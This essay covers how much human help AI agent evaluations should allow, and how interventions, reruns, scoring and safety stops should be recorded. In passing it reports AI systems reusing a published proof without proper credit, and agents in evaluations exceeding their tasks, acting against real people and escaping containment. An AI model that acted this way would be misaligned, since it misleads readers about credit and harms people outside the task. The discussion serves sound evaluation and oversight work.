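A proof can also owe a great deal to someone who never used the system. One of the June problems was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that the mathematician Richard Schwartz solved after working on it off and on for about four years. Three systems solved the variant by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Two reused even its labels without citing it, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

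Under the Google scheme, these solutions could still earn an A for autonomy, since no one helped during the run. The number for importance would have to reflect how much was already in Schwartz's paper. Feng and colleagues don't list AI systems as authors because an author is responsible for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly. In October the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

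## Should a test give the system the help it would get in use?

People who buy, sell or regulate agents want to know how a system will perform in use, where someone may or may not be around to help it. Evaluators disagree about how much help a test should allow to predict this. Some allow none, some remove every obstacle unrelated to what the test measures, and some try to copy the help the system would get in use.

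### Three positions

One option is to allow no help. A company that claims its agent can work overnight unattended needs an unattended run to support the claim. A person who steps in for 30 seconds may have prevented a failure that would have ended the run, and nobody can find out afterwards. An unaided success is also evidence about assisted use, because a user can usually leave a working agent alone, whereas an assisted success is much weaker evidence about unattended use. The drawback is that an unaided failure is hard to interpret, since an agent that stops at a login page gets the same zero as one that could not have done any of the work after logging in.

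Evaluators who want to know what is possible argue for removing every incidental obstacle, because an obstacle hides how the agent would perform on everything after it. Suppose a task has ten stages. The agent always fails the second, which is a CAPTCHA, but has a 95% chance of completing each of the other nine. Its unaided score is zero. If a person solves the CAPTCHA, the agent finishes 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its runs. Anyone who relied on the zero would badly underestimate what the agent could do when a user solved the CAPTCHA by hand, although the 63% applies only when someone does solve it.

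One argument for giving an agent the same help in a test as it would get in use is that the test would better predict how it will perform. If a user will be present to answer questions, a test that forbids questions creates a situation that will never arise in use, and so does a test with the agent's engineers on call. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could sell the same model as a tool whose user approves its actions or as one whose user only watches, and the two products would need different tests. However, it is hard to find out what help users really give.

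The best general rule seems to be that a test should give the system the help it would get in use. By that rule, an unaided test is realistic for a product that will run unattended. Removing obstacles also makes sense when nobody yet knows who will use the system, or when the likely user has a strong reason to remove them.

### Four uses and the help they involve

| Use | Realistic help | Who gives it | Cost |
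|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended security tool | Automatic restarts, and a manual restart at the next routine check | An administrator with the manual | Minutes of work, plus hours without protection |
| Coding agent watched by its user | Missing information, corrections, rejected plans, a restart with a better prompt | The user | The user's time and attention |
| Model misused by a skilled attacker | Almost anything, including patches and taking over steps | The attacker | Expert time, up to what the target is worth |
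| Thousands of copies run by a spammer | Setup and patches made once, and a few clicks per copy | The spammer or low-paid workers | Little per copy, but multiplied by thousands |

Suppose an administrator checks the security tool every morning. A crash at a random moment leaves it down for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. A test could copy this by letting someone restart the tool at nine each morning, using only the published manual. A crash would then cause less downtime than under DARPA's ban on intervention, but more than with the tool's engineers standing by. If the fault returned after every restart, the administrator could only report it and wait for the vendor, so it would be unrealistic for the test to allow a patch within the hour.

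A skilled attacker will restart the model, patch its scaffold, keep the best of many attempts and personally do whatever the model cannot. METR's repairs of easily fixed failures simulate part of this effort. A test that allows all of it also needs to measure how often experts succeed without the model. Otherwise, if an expert writes the hardest part of the attack, the evaluator might mistake the expert's skill for the model's. If experts break into 30% of the target systems by themselves and 35% with the model, the model's contribution is closer to five percentage points than to 35.

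For the spammer, what matters is whether the help has to be repeated for each copy. If *S* is the cost of setup and patches, *N* the number of copies, *c* the computing cost per copy, *h* the cost of human help per copy and *p* the success rate, then:

cost per success = (S / N + c + h) / p

In an invented example, a spammer spends $2,000 on setup and patches for 1,000 copies of an agent, or $2 per copy. Computing costs another $25 per copy, about what the agent in the App Store trial spent on building and submitting its app. Ten minutes of clicking by someone paid $15 an hour adds $2.50 per copy. At a 50% success rate, each success costs $59. If an engineer paid $100 an hour steered each copy for an hour instead of the clicking, each success would cost $254, or still $159 if the advice raised the success rate to 80%.

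A patch takes more skill than a click, but it takes the spammer little effort per copy because one patch helps every copy. A test for this threat should therefore allow patches before the run and a few clicks during it, but no expert advice to individual copies. The spammer can discard failures, so the success rate matters mainly because it affects cost. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting measures such as successes per dollar alongside the best result, which would suit this case well.

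### Why developers are usually the wrong helpers

In many tests, the people available to help are the developers who built the agent. They can read its code, recognise a bug they have seen before and fix it quickly. Hardly any customers can do this, and even professional programmers may know little about the agents they use.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. One relied on an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. Another was unsure what kind of reasoning the agents used, and a third developer had hardly touched the default settings. The researchers had sought out experienced, frequent users, so the average customer probably knows less.

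Developers also don't know what the user wants. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), participants often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. A developer standing in for the user can only guess at such preferences, so the test omits help that customers could give. It also includes help that they could not give, such as fixing the browser.

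Help from developers is realistic in some cases, however, provided that the evaluator counts their hours as part of the cost. A company may use its own agent in-house, or a large customer may pay the vendor's engineers to work alongside its staff.

### How users step in

Of the four uses, the watched coding agent is the hardest to reproduce in a test, because its users can help in so many ways. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 mostly supervised the agent before and after it worked. They wrote standing instructions, set limits, agreed a plan with the agent, and reviewed the finished code. They seldom watched it live. Many gave it small pieces of work, which left less to watch, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. One found that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when given better information, and preferred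 to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews only show what people say they do. Records of real sessions broadly agree with the interviews. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one request and the agent's response to it. In another 45.7% they objected to what it had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. A language model classified these objections, and the volunteers were early adopters, but objections were about ten times as common as interruptions.

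Users also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people new to its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it act without asking permission, and they stepped in when something looked wrong.

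The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of cases). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If a test of a watched coding agent allowed restarts but no information, it would leave out the most common kind of help.

#### People differ in how much they help

Guo and colleagues recorded what 20 people did while using an agent for web tasks. Each person completed ten tasks of their own choice and ten set by the researchers, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back.

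The resulting collection, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions. The paper reports totals of 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people, which would mean people took 35% of the steps. Its averages per session, however, imply only about 500 human steps, or 16%. The true share is uncertain, but even 16% is too much to call the results the agent's own work.

People stepped in to correct a mistake or break a loop, to add a preference, and to get past things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

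- hands-off users, who almost never intervened;
- hands-on users, who intervened often and swapped control with the agent;
- collaborative users, who made brief corrections and handed control back;
- takeover users, who stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, so another analysis might divide people differently. But everyone did the same ten assigned tasks with the same agent, yet the help they gave ranged from almost none to repeated exchanges of control. An evaluator who has one person act as the user is choosing one of these styles, perhaps without noticing.

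#### People disagree about when to help

The near-chance agreement on timing in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* comes from a single run, in which an agent took 56 actions to repair a fault in an astronomy program. Using the same written guidelines, the three reviewers marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. There was no action that all three marked, and two of them agreed on only six. One reviewer initially marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after clearer instructions.

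The agent eventually fixed the fault without any of this help, although some of it might have saved time. One run and three people are too few to show how much users disagree in general, but they suggest that "help whenever a user would" is too vague an instruction for a test.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses a narrower criterion. A language model reads the agent's proposed action and what happened next, then judges whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to finish the task. Untidy work does not justify intervention, nor does a mistake the agent is already correcting. Using this criterion could make a scripted helper more consistent, but not more like a user, who has to decide without seeing what happens next.

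#### Watching is not the same as noticing

A user who is present may still miss a serious mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, though they rejected 39% of its plans. In an experiment, the company had a research vendor replace one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

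Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, and they might have been more careful in normal use. Even so, an evaluator who reads every command would probably protect the agent far better than its customers do, and the test would make the product look safer than it is.

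### Writing the help into the test

Evaluators can avoid relying on a helper's judgement by making the help part of the task, so that every system receives the same help. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called InterruptBench. A language model split each of 165 web tasks into a faulty or incomplete first request and one or more later messages that corrected or completed it. A message could add a requirement, revise a mistake or retract a detail. The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed every message to reach the correct answer.

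They first ran each agent on the initial request alone and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run through 60% of those actions, inserted the new message, and let the agent continue. In one task, the user asks for the difference between walking and driving times to a university, and later adds that the trip starts from Randyland. To succeed, the agent had to change the starting point and recalculate the route, but an unsuccessful agent kept the old starting point and reported the wrong times.

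The table gives success rates for four of the six models with up to three messages of mixed kinds.

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Without the messages, the agent was working on the wrong task, so the rise from 5.5% to 41.8% does not measure how much a user's help improves an agent that already has clear instructions. The comparison between models is more useful. The models look almost equal with no messages, but Opus 4.5 succeeds three times as often as Mistral Large 3 when both receive all three. To find out how much of that gap comes from handling interruptions, an evaluator would also need each model's score when it gets the complete request at the start.

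The messages rarely did harm. In a separate test with one added requirement, Opus 4.5 completed 70 tasks that it had failed without the message, and failed only one that it had completed without it. Each of the other models failed between two and five tasks that it had completed without the message. The vague automatic warnings in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues ruined far more runs.

#### Simulated partners and real ones

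A fixed script cannot answer an agent's questions. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) let agents work with a partner who could send messages and edit the work at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In one version, a language model played the partner, using hidden information about what the user wanted. In the other, 99 people took part in 150 sessions.

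Work done with the simulated partner was often better but less likely to be delivered. On trip planning, the agent based on GPT-4o averaged 0.591 out of 1 alone and 0.667 with the partner. But those averages cover only the plans it delivered within the 30-step limit. It delivered 87.3% of plans alone and 73.5% with the partner. If a missing plan counts as zero, the agent scored slightly higher alone (0.516) than with the partner (0.490).

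Every session with a real person produced a result. People preferred the joint work to what the agent produced alone in 86% of comparisons for trip planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for reviewing earlier research. Part of that advantage arose because the agent working alone received only the original request and could not learn the user's preferences along the way. The agents used 2024 models, and newer ones may gain less from a partner or make better use of one. The difference in completion rates is still informative, because the simulated partner lacked people's persistence in getting a stalled job finished.

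In other respects, simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service test. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the models. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and complain less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

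Making simulated users behave more like people is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Two recent tests of coding agents, *SWE-Together* (2026) and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), base their simulated users on recordings of real sessions, so the requests reflect what someone actually wanted. But when a new agent makes a mistake that the recorded agent did not, the simulator has to invent the user's reaction.

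### Comparability, skill and risk

Supporters of unaided tests have a good case that realistic help makes systems hard to compare. If one agent gets two hints and another gets five, their scores reflect different tests. Evaluators can reduce this problem by standardizing the conditions of the help instead of its content. Every system could get helpers from the same pool, with the same information and a ten-minute limit. An agent that asks better questions would then get better answers, as it would in use.

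*SWE-Together* also reports how much correction each agent needed, separately from whether its code was right, so that an agent needing ten corrections does not look equal to one needing two. These measures work within one test, but results from different teams are still easier to compare when the agents had no help. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their own trials are harder to compare because they think standardisation is part of what stops benchmarks from capturing real work.

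The helper's skill is a harder problem. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete shopping tasks with the same agent. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Results also vary when a simulator replaces people. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's score on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

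This is a reason to test with several kinds of helper rather than exclude help. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with experts and 40% with beginners. If three quarters of its customers are beginners, it will succeed about 50% of the time in use, and a test with experts alone would overstate its success rate by 30 percentage points. Recruiting enough people is expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

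Unaided scores can also understate risk, as the zero in the ten-stage example does. That zero is correct for unattended use, but it should not be cited as evidence of safety. Copying the help of an average user could still understate the risk, because people who set out to misuse a model are unlikely to be average. An evaluator concerned with misuse should copy the most capable helper who has a plausible reason to help.

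Even a test that matches the help an agent gets in use goes out of date as people and models change. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In December, a test based on the August figure would have included more help than staff were giving the agent in their work.

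## What should an intervention rule say, and what should be reported?

Evaluators need to write down how much help a test allows before the first run. Otherwise the people running the test will decide case by case, knowing how each decision affects the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends defining the construct (what the test is meant to measure) precisely and in advance. It also treats preregistration (agreeing on objectives and methods before collecting data) as best practice.

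### What to settle before the run

Suppose a company wants an agent to collect invoices from its suppliers' websites and enter them in its accounts. It plans 20 runs of about two hours, each with a different supplier, and could adopt the following rule.

| Matter | The company's rule (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Construct | How often the agent enters every invoice correctly with no help after the start |
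| Second score | The same, but a person clears login checks |
| Permitted help | When a website asks for a login code, the operator enters it. The operator tells the agent nothing about the invoices |
| Who decides | An auditor who does not work for the developer and does not know how the run was going |
| Reruns | One per run, and only if server records show that the company's test equipment failed |
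| Restart or resume | Restart, after removing everything the first attempt entered |
| Unforeseen cases | The operator may help if the run would otherwise end. The run then counts as an unaided failure, and the auditor decides later whether it counts in the second score |
| Safety | Anyone watching may stop a run at once |

The clause on permitted help specifies both the event that allows the operator to intervene and what the operator may do in response. A phrase such as "minor technical assistance" would leave both to the operator's judgement, and people disagree widely about when to step in.

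The developer's engineers usually understand a fault best, so they should help diagnose it, but someone with no stake in the score should decide what to do. That person should not know how well the run was going, because a crash should be handled the same way in a good run as in a bad one. METR's 2024 guidelines have an outside reviewer check such decisions against the transcripts afterwards. This can expose a bad decision, but it is too late to undo the effect of a hint the agent has already received. A small research team with no independent person to ask can at least write narrower clauses, so that fewer cases need a decision.

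The limit on reruns must apply to successes as well as failures. NAAIMES advises evaluators who find a bug to document it, consider rerunning the affected part of the evaluation, and record any fix. If a faulty server slowed runs 6 to 9 and two of them still succeeded, all four runs were affected. Rerunning only the two failures would bias the score upwards.

Restarting suits this company because a lost run sets it back two hours at most. If a run lasted several days, the company might prefer to resume from the last saved state.

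No single rule covers every case. A vote like the one in DARPA's arbitration process would come too late for a run that has just stalled. The company's default lets the operator act immediately and keeps the evidence from the rest of the run, without raising the unaided score. Someone evaluating dangerous capabilities would need to make the assisted score the main one, because the default would otherwise understate what the agent could do.

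### How Inspect and Hawk record help

When an operator sends a message to a running agent, Inspect adds it to the transcript and labels the operator as its source, according to UK AISI. Readers can therefore distinguish it from the original instructions. Inspect also records when an operator interrupts the agent or cancels the run.

If the evaluator has given the agent a tool for asking questions and the agent uses it to ask for help, the person's answer appears as the tool's result. A reader who searched only for operator messages would miss it.

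Some agents need code changes before they can receive messages from an operator. Without those changes, a person can watch the agent and cancel its run but cannot steer it through Inspect. An evaluator who wants to rule out such steering can leave the agent unmodified.

METR's platform, Hawk, offers the same controls remotely. According to METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)*, an evaluator can also require approval for certain actions, such as every command the agent types. The agent then waits until someone approves the action, rejects it or ends the run. A reviewer who rejects every wrong command is steering the agent.

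Waiting for approval can also lower the score. By default, Hawk waits indefinitely, but the evaluator can set a period after which it rejects the action automatically. Any time limit on the run keeps counting during the wait. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour limit and the approval period is 60 minutes. If it requests approval twice during the night and nobody responds, it loses a quarter of its time and receives two automatic rejections. Evaluators should report waiting time separately so that readers do not attribute the reviewer's delay to the agent.

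These records show what an operator did through the software. UK AISI does not describe a field for the operator's name, the reason for the action or the person who authorised it. An operator who restarts a supplier's test server or logs in to a website from another computer bypasses the controls. The helper may be an AI agent, since METR designed the channel for agents as well as people. METR's sample program for reviewing actions either approves all of them or rejects all of them.

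### What goes in an intervention log

Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting when, why and how developers intervened. Readers need a few more fields to recalculate the score. This entry describes one of the company's runs.

| Field | Entry for run 12 |
|---|---|
| Time and step | 10:42, 67 minutes into the run, step 58 |
| Reason | The supplier's website asked for a code that it had sent to the company's phone |
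| Who raised it | The agent, through its question tool |
| Action | The operator typed the code into the login page |
| Kind of help | Clearing an obstacle |
| Information given to the agent | None about the invoices |
| Operator | An accounts clerk, independent of the developer |
| Authority | The clause on login codes |
| What the operator had seen | The login page only |
| Changes to the scaffold or model | None |
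| Time | 2 minutes of work; the agent waited 9 minutes |
| Outcome | The agent entered every invoice correctly |
| Effect on scores | Failure when unaided, success with login checks cleared |
| Left behind | An open login session, which the operator closed after the run |

Recording what the operator had seen helps readers judge whether the operator chose a promising run to rescue. The log should quote any hint word for word, because a small change in wording can give away the answer. For a patch, it should identify the old and new versions and the step at which the agent switched.

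The log should also include requests for help that the operator refused. Suppose agents asked for help with a login check in five runs, and the operator helped only in the three that were going well. A log of only those three interventions would look complete, and readers couldn't tell that the operator had chosen which runs to help.

### Twenty runs and four scores

The company's agent succeeds unaided in nine runs. Two runs end because the test server crashes, and one of them succeeds on the permitted rerun. Three runs stop at a login check and succeed once the operator clears it. In another run, the operator breaks the rule by telling the agent that the supplier lists credit notes on a separate page, and the agent then succeeds. The remaining five runs fail.

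| What counts as success | Calculation | Score | Claim that the score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided runs, with crashes as failures | 9 / 20 | 45% | The agent and this server, left alone, completed 45% of the runs |
| Also the successful rerun | 10 / 20 | 50% | The agent can do about half of these jobs unaided if the server keeps running |
| Also the runs with login checks cleared | 13 / 20 | 65% | The agent can do about two thirds of these jobs if someone enters login codes |
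| Also the run with the hint | 14 / 20 | 70% | The agent and this operator together completed 70% of the jobs |

A buyer who plans to use the same server and leave it unattended should rely on the 45%. If the buyer will run the agent on more reliable equipment, 50% is the better estimate of its unaided performance. The 65% is the most useful figure for an office where a clerk can enter codes. It is also more relevant than the 45% to someone worried about misuse, because a criminal could enter the codes too.

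The 70% score is hard to use for prediction because only one run received a hint. Some of the five failed runs might have succeeded if the operator had helped there too. The company cannot describe 70% as the agent's score with hints allowed unless it offers hints on the same terms in every run. Hints could also cause some runs that succeeded unaided to fail, as interventions did in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues.

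Alongside the 65%, the company should report every run in which the operator cleared a login check, including those that failed. If the operator did this in five runs and two failed for other reasons, reporting only the three successes might lead a reader to think that the agent always succeeds after a login.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report their uncertainty, which is large with only 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the unaided score is about 26% to 66%. But the gap between 45% and 70% comes almost entirely from the counting rule, because the four scores describe the same runs apart from one rerun. Two companies could test the same agent on the same jobs and honestly publish scores 25 points apart.

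The company could avoid most of the confusion with a short statement: "The agent completed 9 of 20 runs unaided. Our server crashed in two other runs, and one of these succeeded on a rerun. An operator cleared login checks in five runs, three of which succeeded, and gave a hint in one other run, which also succeeded." Readers can calculate all four scores from this.

### What current guidance asks for

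Current guidance covers preparing a test in much more detail than helping an agent during a run. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's summary, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The summary does not mention human help. NIST (2026) also took comments until October 6 on another draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework.

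NAAIMES builds on AI 800-2 and comes closer to recommending an intervention log. It recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to improve performance record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends keeping complete logs, including the exact model and code versions, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. But these practices concern changes between runs. The guidance largely leaves agentic and open-world evaluations, where mid-run help is most common, to other publications, including METR's protocol and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

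It does distinguish between scoring outputs, which evaluators should always do in the same way for different models, and obtaining them, which may vary with the purpose of the test. The same distinction would suit a rule on help. One evaluator could allow login help and another could forbid it, but each should count help in the same way for every agent it tests.

According to *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026), the checklist for agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 covers the tasks, the test environment and the scoring. One of its questions is whether evaluators remove the traces of earlier runs when tasks are supposed to be independent. That check would reveal a careless restart, but not who ordered it or why.

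*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives developers a checklist for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons. One item is elicitation, and evaluators could report repairs there. Readers would still need to know whether a repair came before the run or during it, and who decided on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the checklist with three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what companies disclosed before they had a common standard.

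*STREAM (ChemBio)* also proposes that developers give details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. Evaluators could do the same with intervention logs. A log that explained how an operator got an agent past an obstacle in a weapons-related task might help a malicious reader, but a count of interventions by type would be safe to publish.

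### When a run's effects continue after it ends

A run ends when the evaluator stops asking the agent for actions, but the actions already taken may still be having effects. An email may be on its way, or a website may be processing a form. Casheekar and Tangirala separate two problems this creates: later events can change a result the evaluator has already scored, and one run can alter the conditions of the next.

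They demonstrated both with an experiment that replayed fixed actions without an AI model. Each action asked a service to store a value. The service confirmed the request immediately but stored the value 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. The researchers ran 50 trials at each delay, and the result depended on when they scored the trial.

| Treatment of unfinished requests | Successes in 200 trials |
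|---|---|
| Score immediately | 50 |
| Wait until the service finishes | 200 |
| Cancel, confirm the cancellation, then score | 50 |

The same actions therefore scored either 25% or 100%. In a second test, the researchers tested pairs of runs that shared a service. In 150 of 200 pairs, a delayed request from the first run changed the value scored in the second. This never happened when the runs stored their values separately, or when the researchers waited for the first run's request to finish before resetting the service. The researchers chose the delays, so the results don't measure how often the problem affects real benchmarks.

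Actions from a crashed run can still take effect after the team restarts it. For example, the invoice agent might submit an entry just before the server crashes, and the accounting software might post it ten minutes later, after the team has cleared the accounts and started again. The new attempt may then find an invoice it never entered, or enter the same invoice a second time. The team should list every action the old run started, wait for each one to finish or confirm that it was cancelled, and only then restore the accounts.

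Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" for this list. For each unfinished operation, it records the action that started it, the system responsible, an identifier such as a job number, its status when the run ended, its possible outcomes, and how it could affect another run. They recommend reporting the result as unresolved if the evaluator cannot establish how an important operation ended.

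The evaluator also has to say which result the score measures. In the App Store trial, an evaluator could have scored "submitted an app" on the first day, but "published an app" only after Apple's ten-day review.

Public documentation often omits these points. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the documentation for ten agent benchmarks. For eight, it clearly explained what was reset or deliberately kept between runs, but for only three did it give clear evidence for treating runs as separate. In six, agents could start operations that might be left unfinished, but the documentation did not report what happens to them. A single reviewer classified the benchmarks, which may also have safeguards that are not publicly documented.

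### Stopping a run for safety

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a security incident during a model evaluation had affected the AI company Hugging Face. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) discusses the incident as a failure to contain an AI agent. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their task and acted against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

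In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to this kind of risk with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises these organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, build ways to block or stop an agent's activity quickly, and practise using them.

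Anyone watching a run, or an automatic monitor, should be able to stop it without asking permission. The organisers have to arrange this beforehand. In Hawk, for example, only people with write access to all the models a run uses can connect to its controls, so someone on night duty without that access could not use those controls to stop the run.

The power to stop a run must override the scoring rules, because those rules give people reasons to hesitate. If a stopped run cannot count as a success, the developer's staff may wait to see whether the agent corrects itself. If every intervention requires the auditor's consent, the agent may do harm while the operator looks for the auditor.

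A team could also abuse an unlimited power to stop runs, for example by halting a failing run "for safety" and asking for a fresh attempt. The rule can prevent this by letting anyone stop a run but allowing only the independent person to decide what happens next, and by keeping the original run in the total.

Inspect and Hawk each let a person who cancels a run either score the work done so far or record an error. Neither option is quite right for a safety stop. If the partial work is scored, the run will usually count as an ordinary failure. If an error is recorded, the agent may get to attempt the task again, because Inspect can automatically rerun tasks that ended in errors. Evaluators should therefore add a separate label, such as "halted for safety", and exclude these runs from automatic reruns.

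How to count a halted run depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. If it is meant to show unaided performance, the run counts as a failure when the agent caused the stop and the finished product would have the same safeguard, because a customer would not have received the work. In a test of dangerous capabilities, counting such a run as a failure could be badly misleading, because an agent that broke its limits more often would trigger more stops, score lower and look less capable.

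Suppose a monitor had stopped two of the invoice agent's nine successful runs before they finished. The unaided score would be 35% if the company counted the halted runs as failures and 45% if it assumed they would have succeeded. For a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator should report that range and the number of stops. Evidence of how far the agent had got may justify narrowing the range. If an investigation finds that the agent had done nothing wrong, the evaluator can treat the stop as an equipment fault and allow the usual rerun.

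Stopping the agent may not stop every operation it has started. Casheekar and Tangirala warn that waiting for an operation to finish can allow harm, while cancelling it can change the outcome. They therefore want safety controls to be separate from the scoring procedure. An operator who sees a dangerous pending request should cancel it, even though nobody will then learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

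The intervention log can also help investigators work out what went wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that breach its limits without instructions from its operator or an attacker. If an operator had typed "try another way in" an hour before the breach, investigators would need to see that message to decide whether the agent had acted on its own.

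A saved state makes it easy to resume a halted run, but the agencies advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment first. After its August incident, the UK's AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By October 1 it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and it announced that it could resume most evaluation activity. Such changes can alter what a test measures. An agent with restricted internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker, so evaluators should not compare its score directly with one from before the restrictions.
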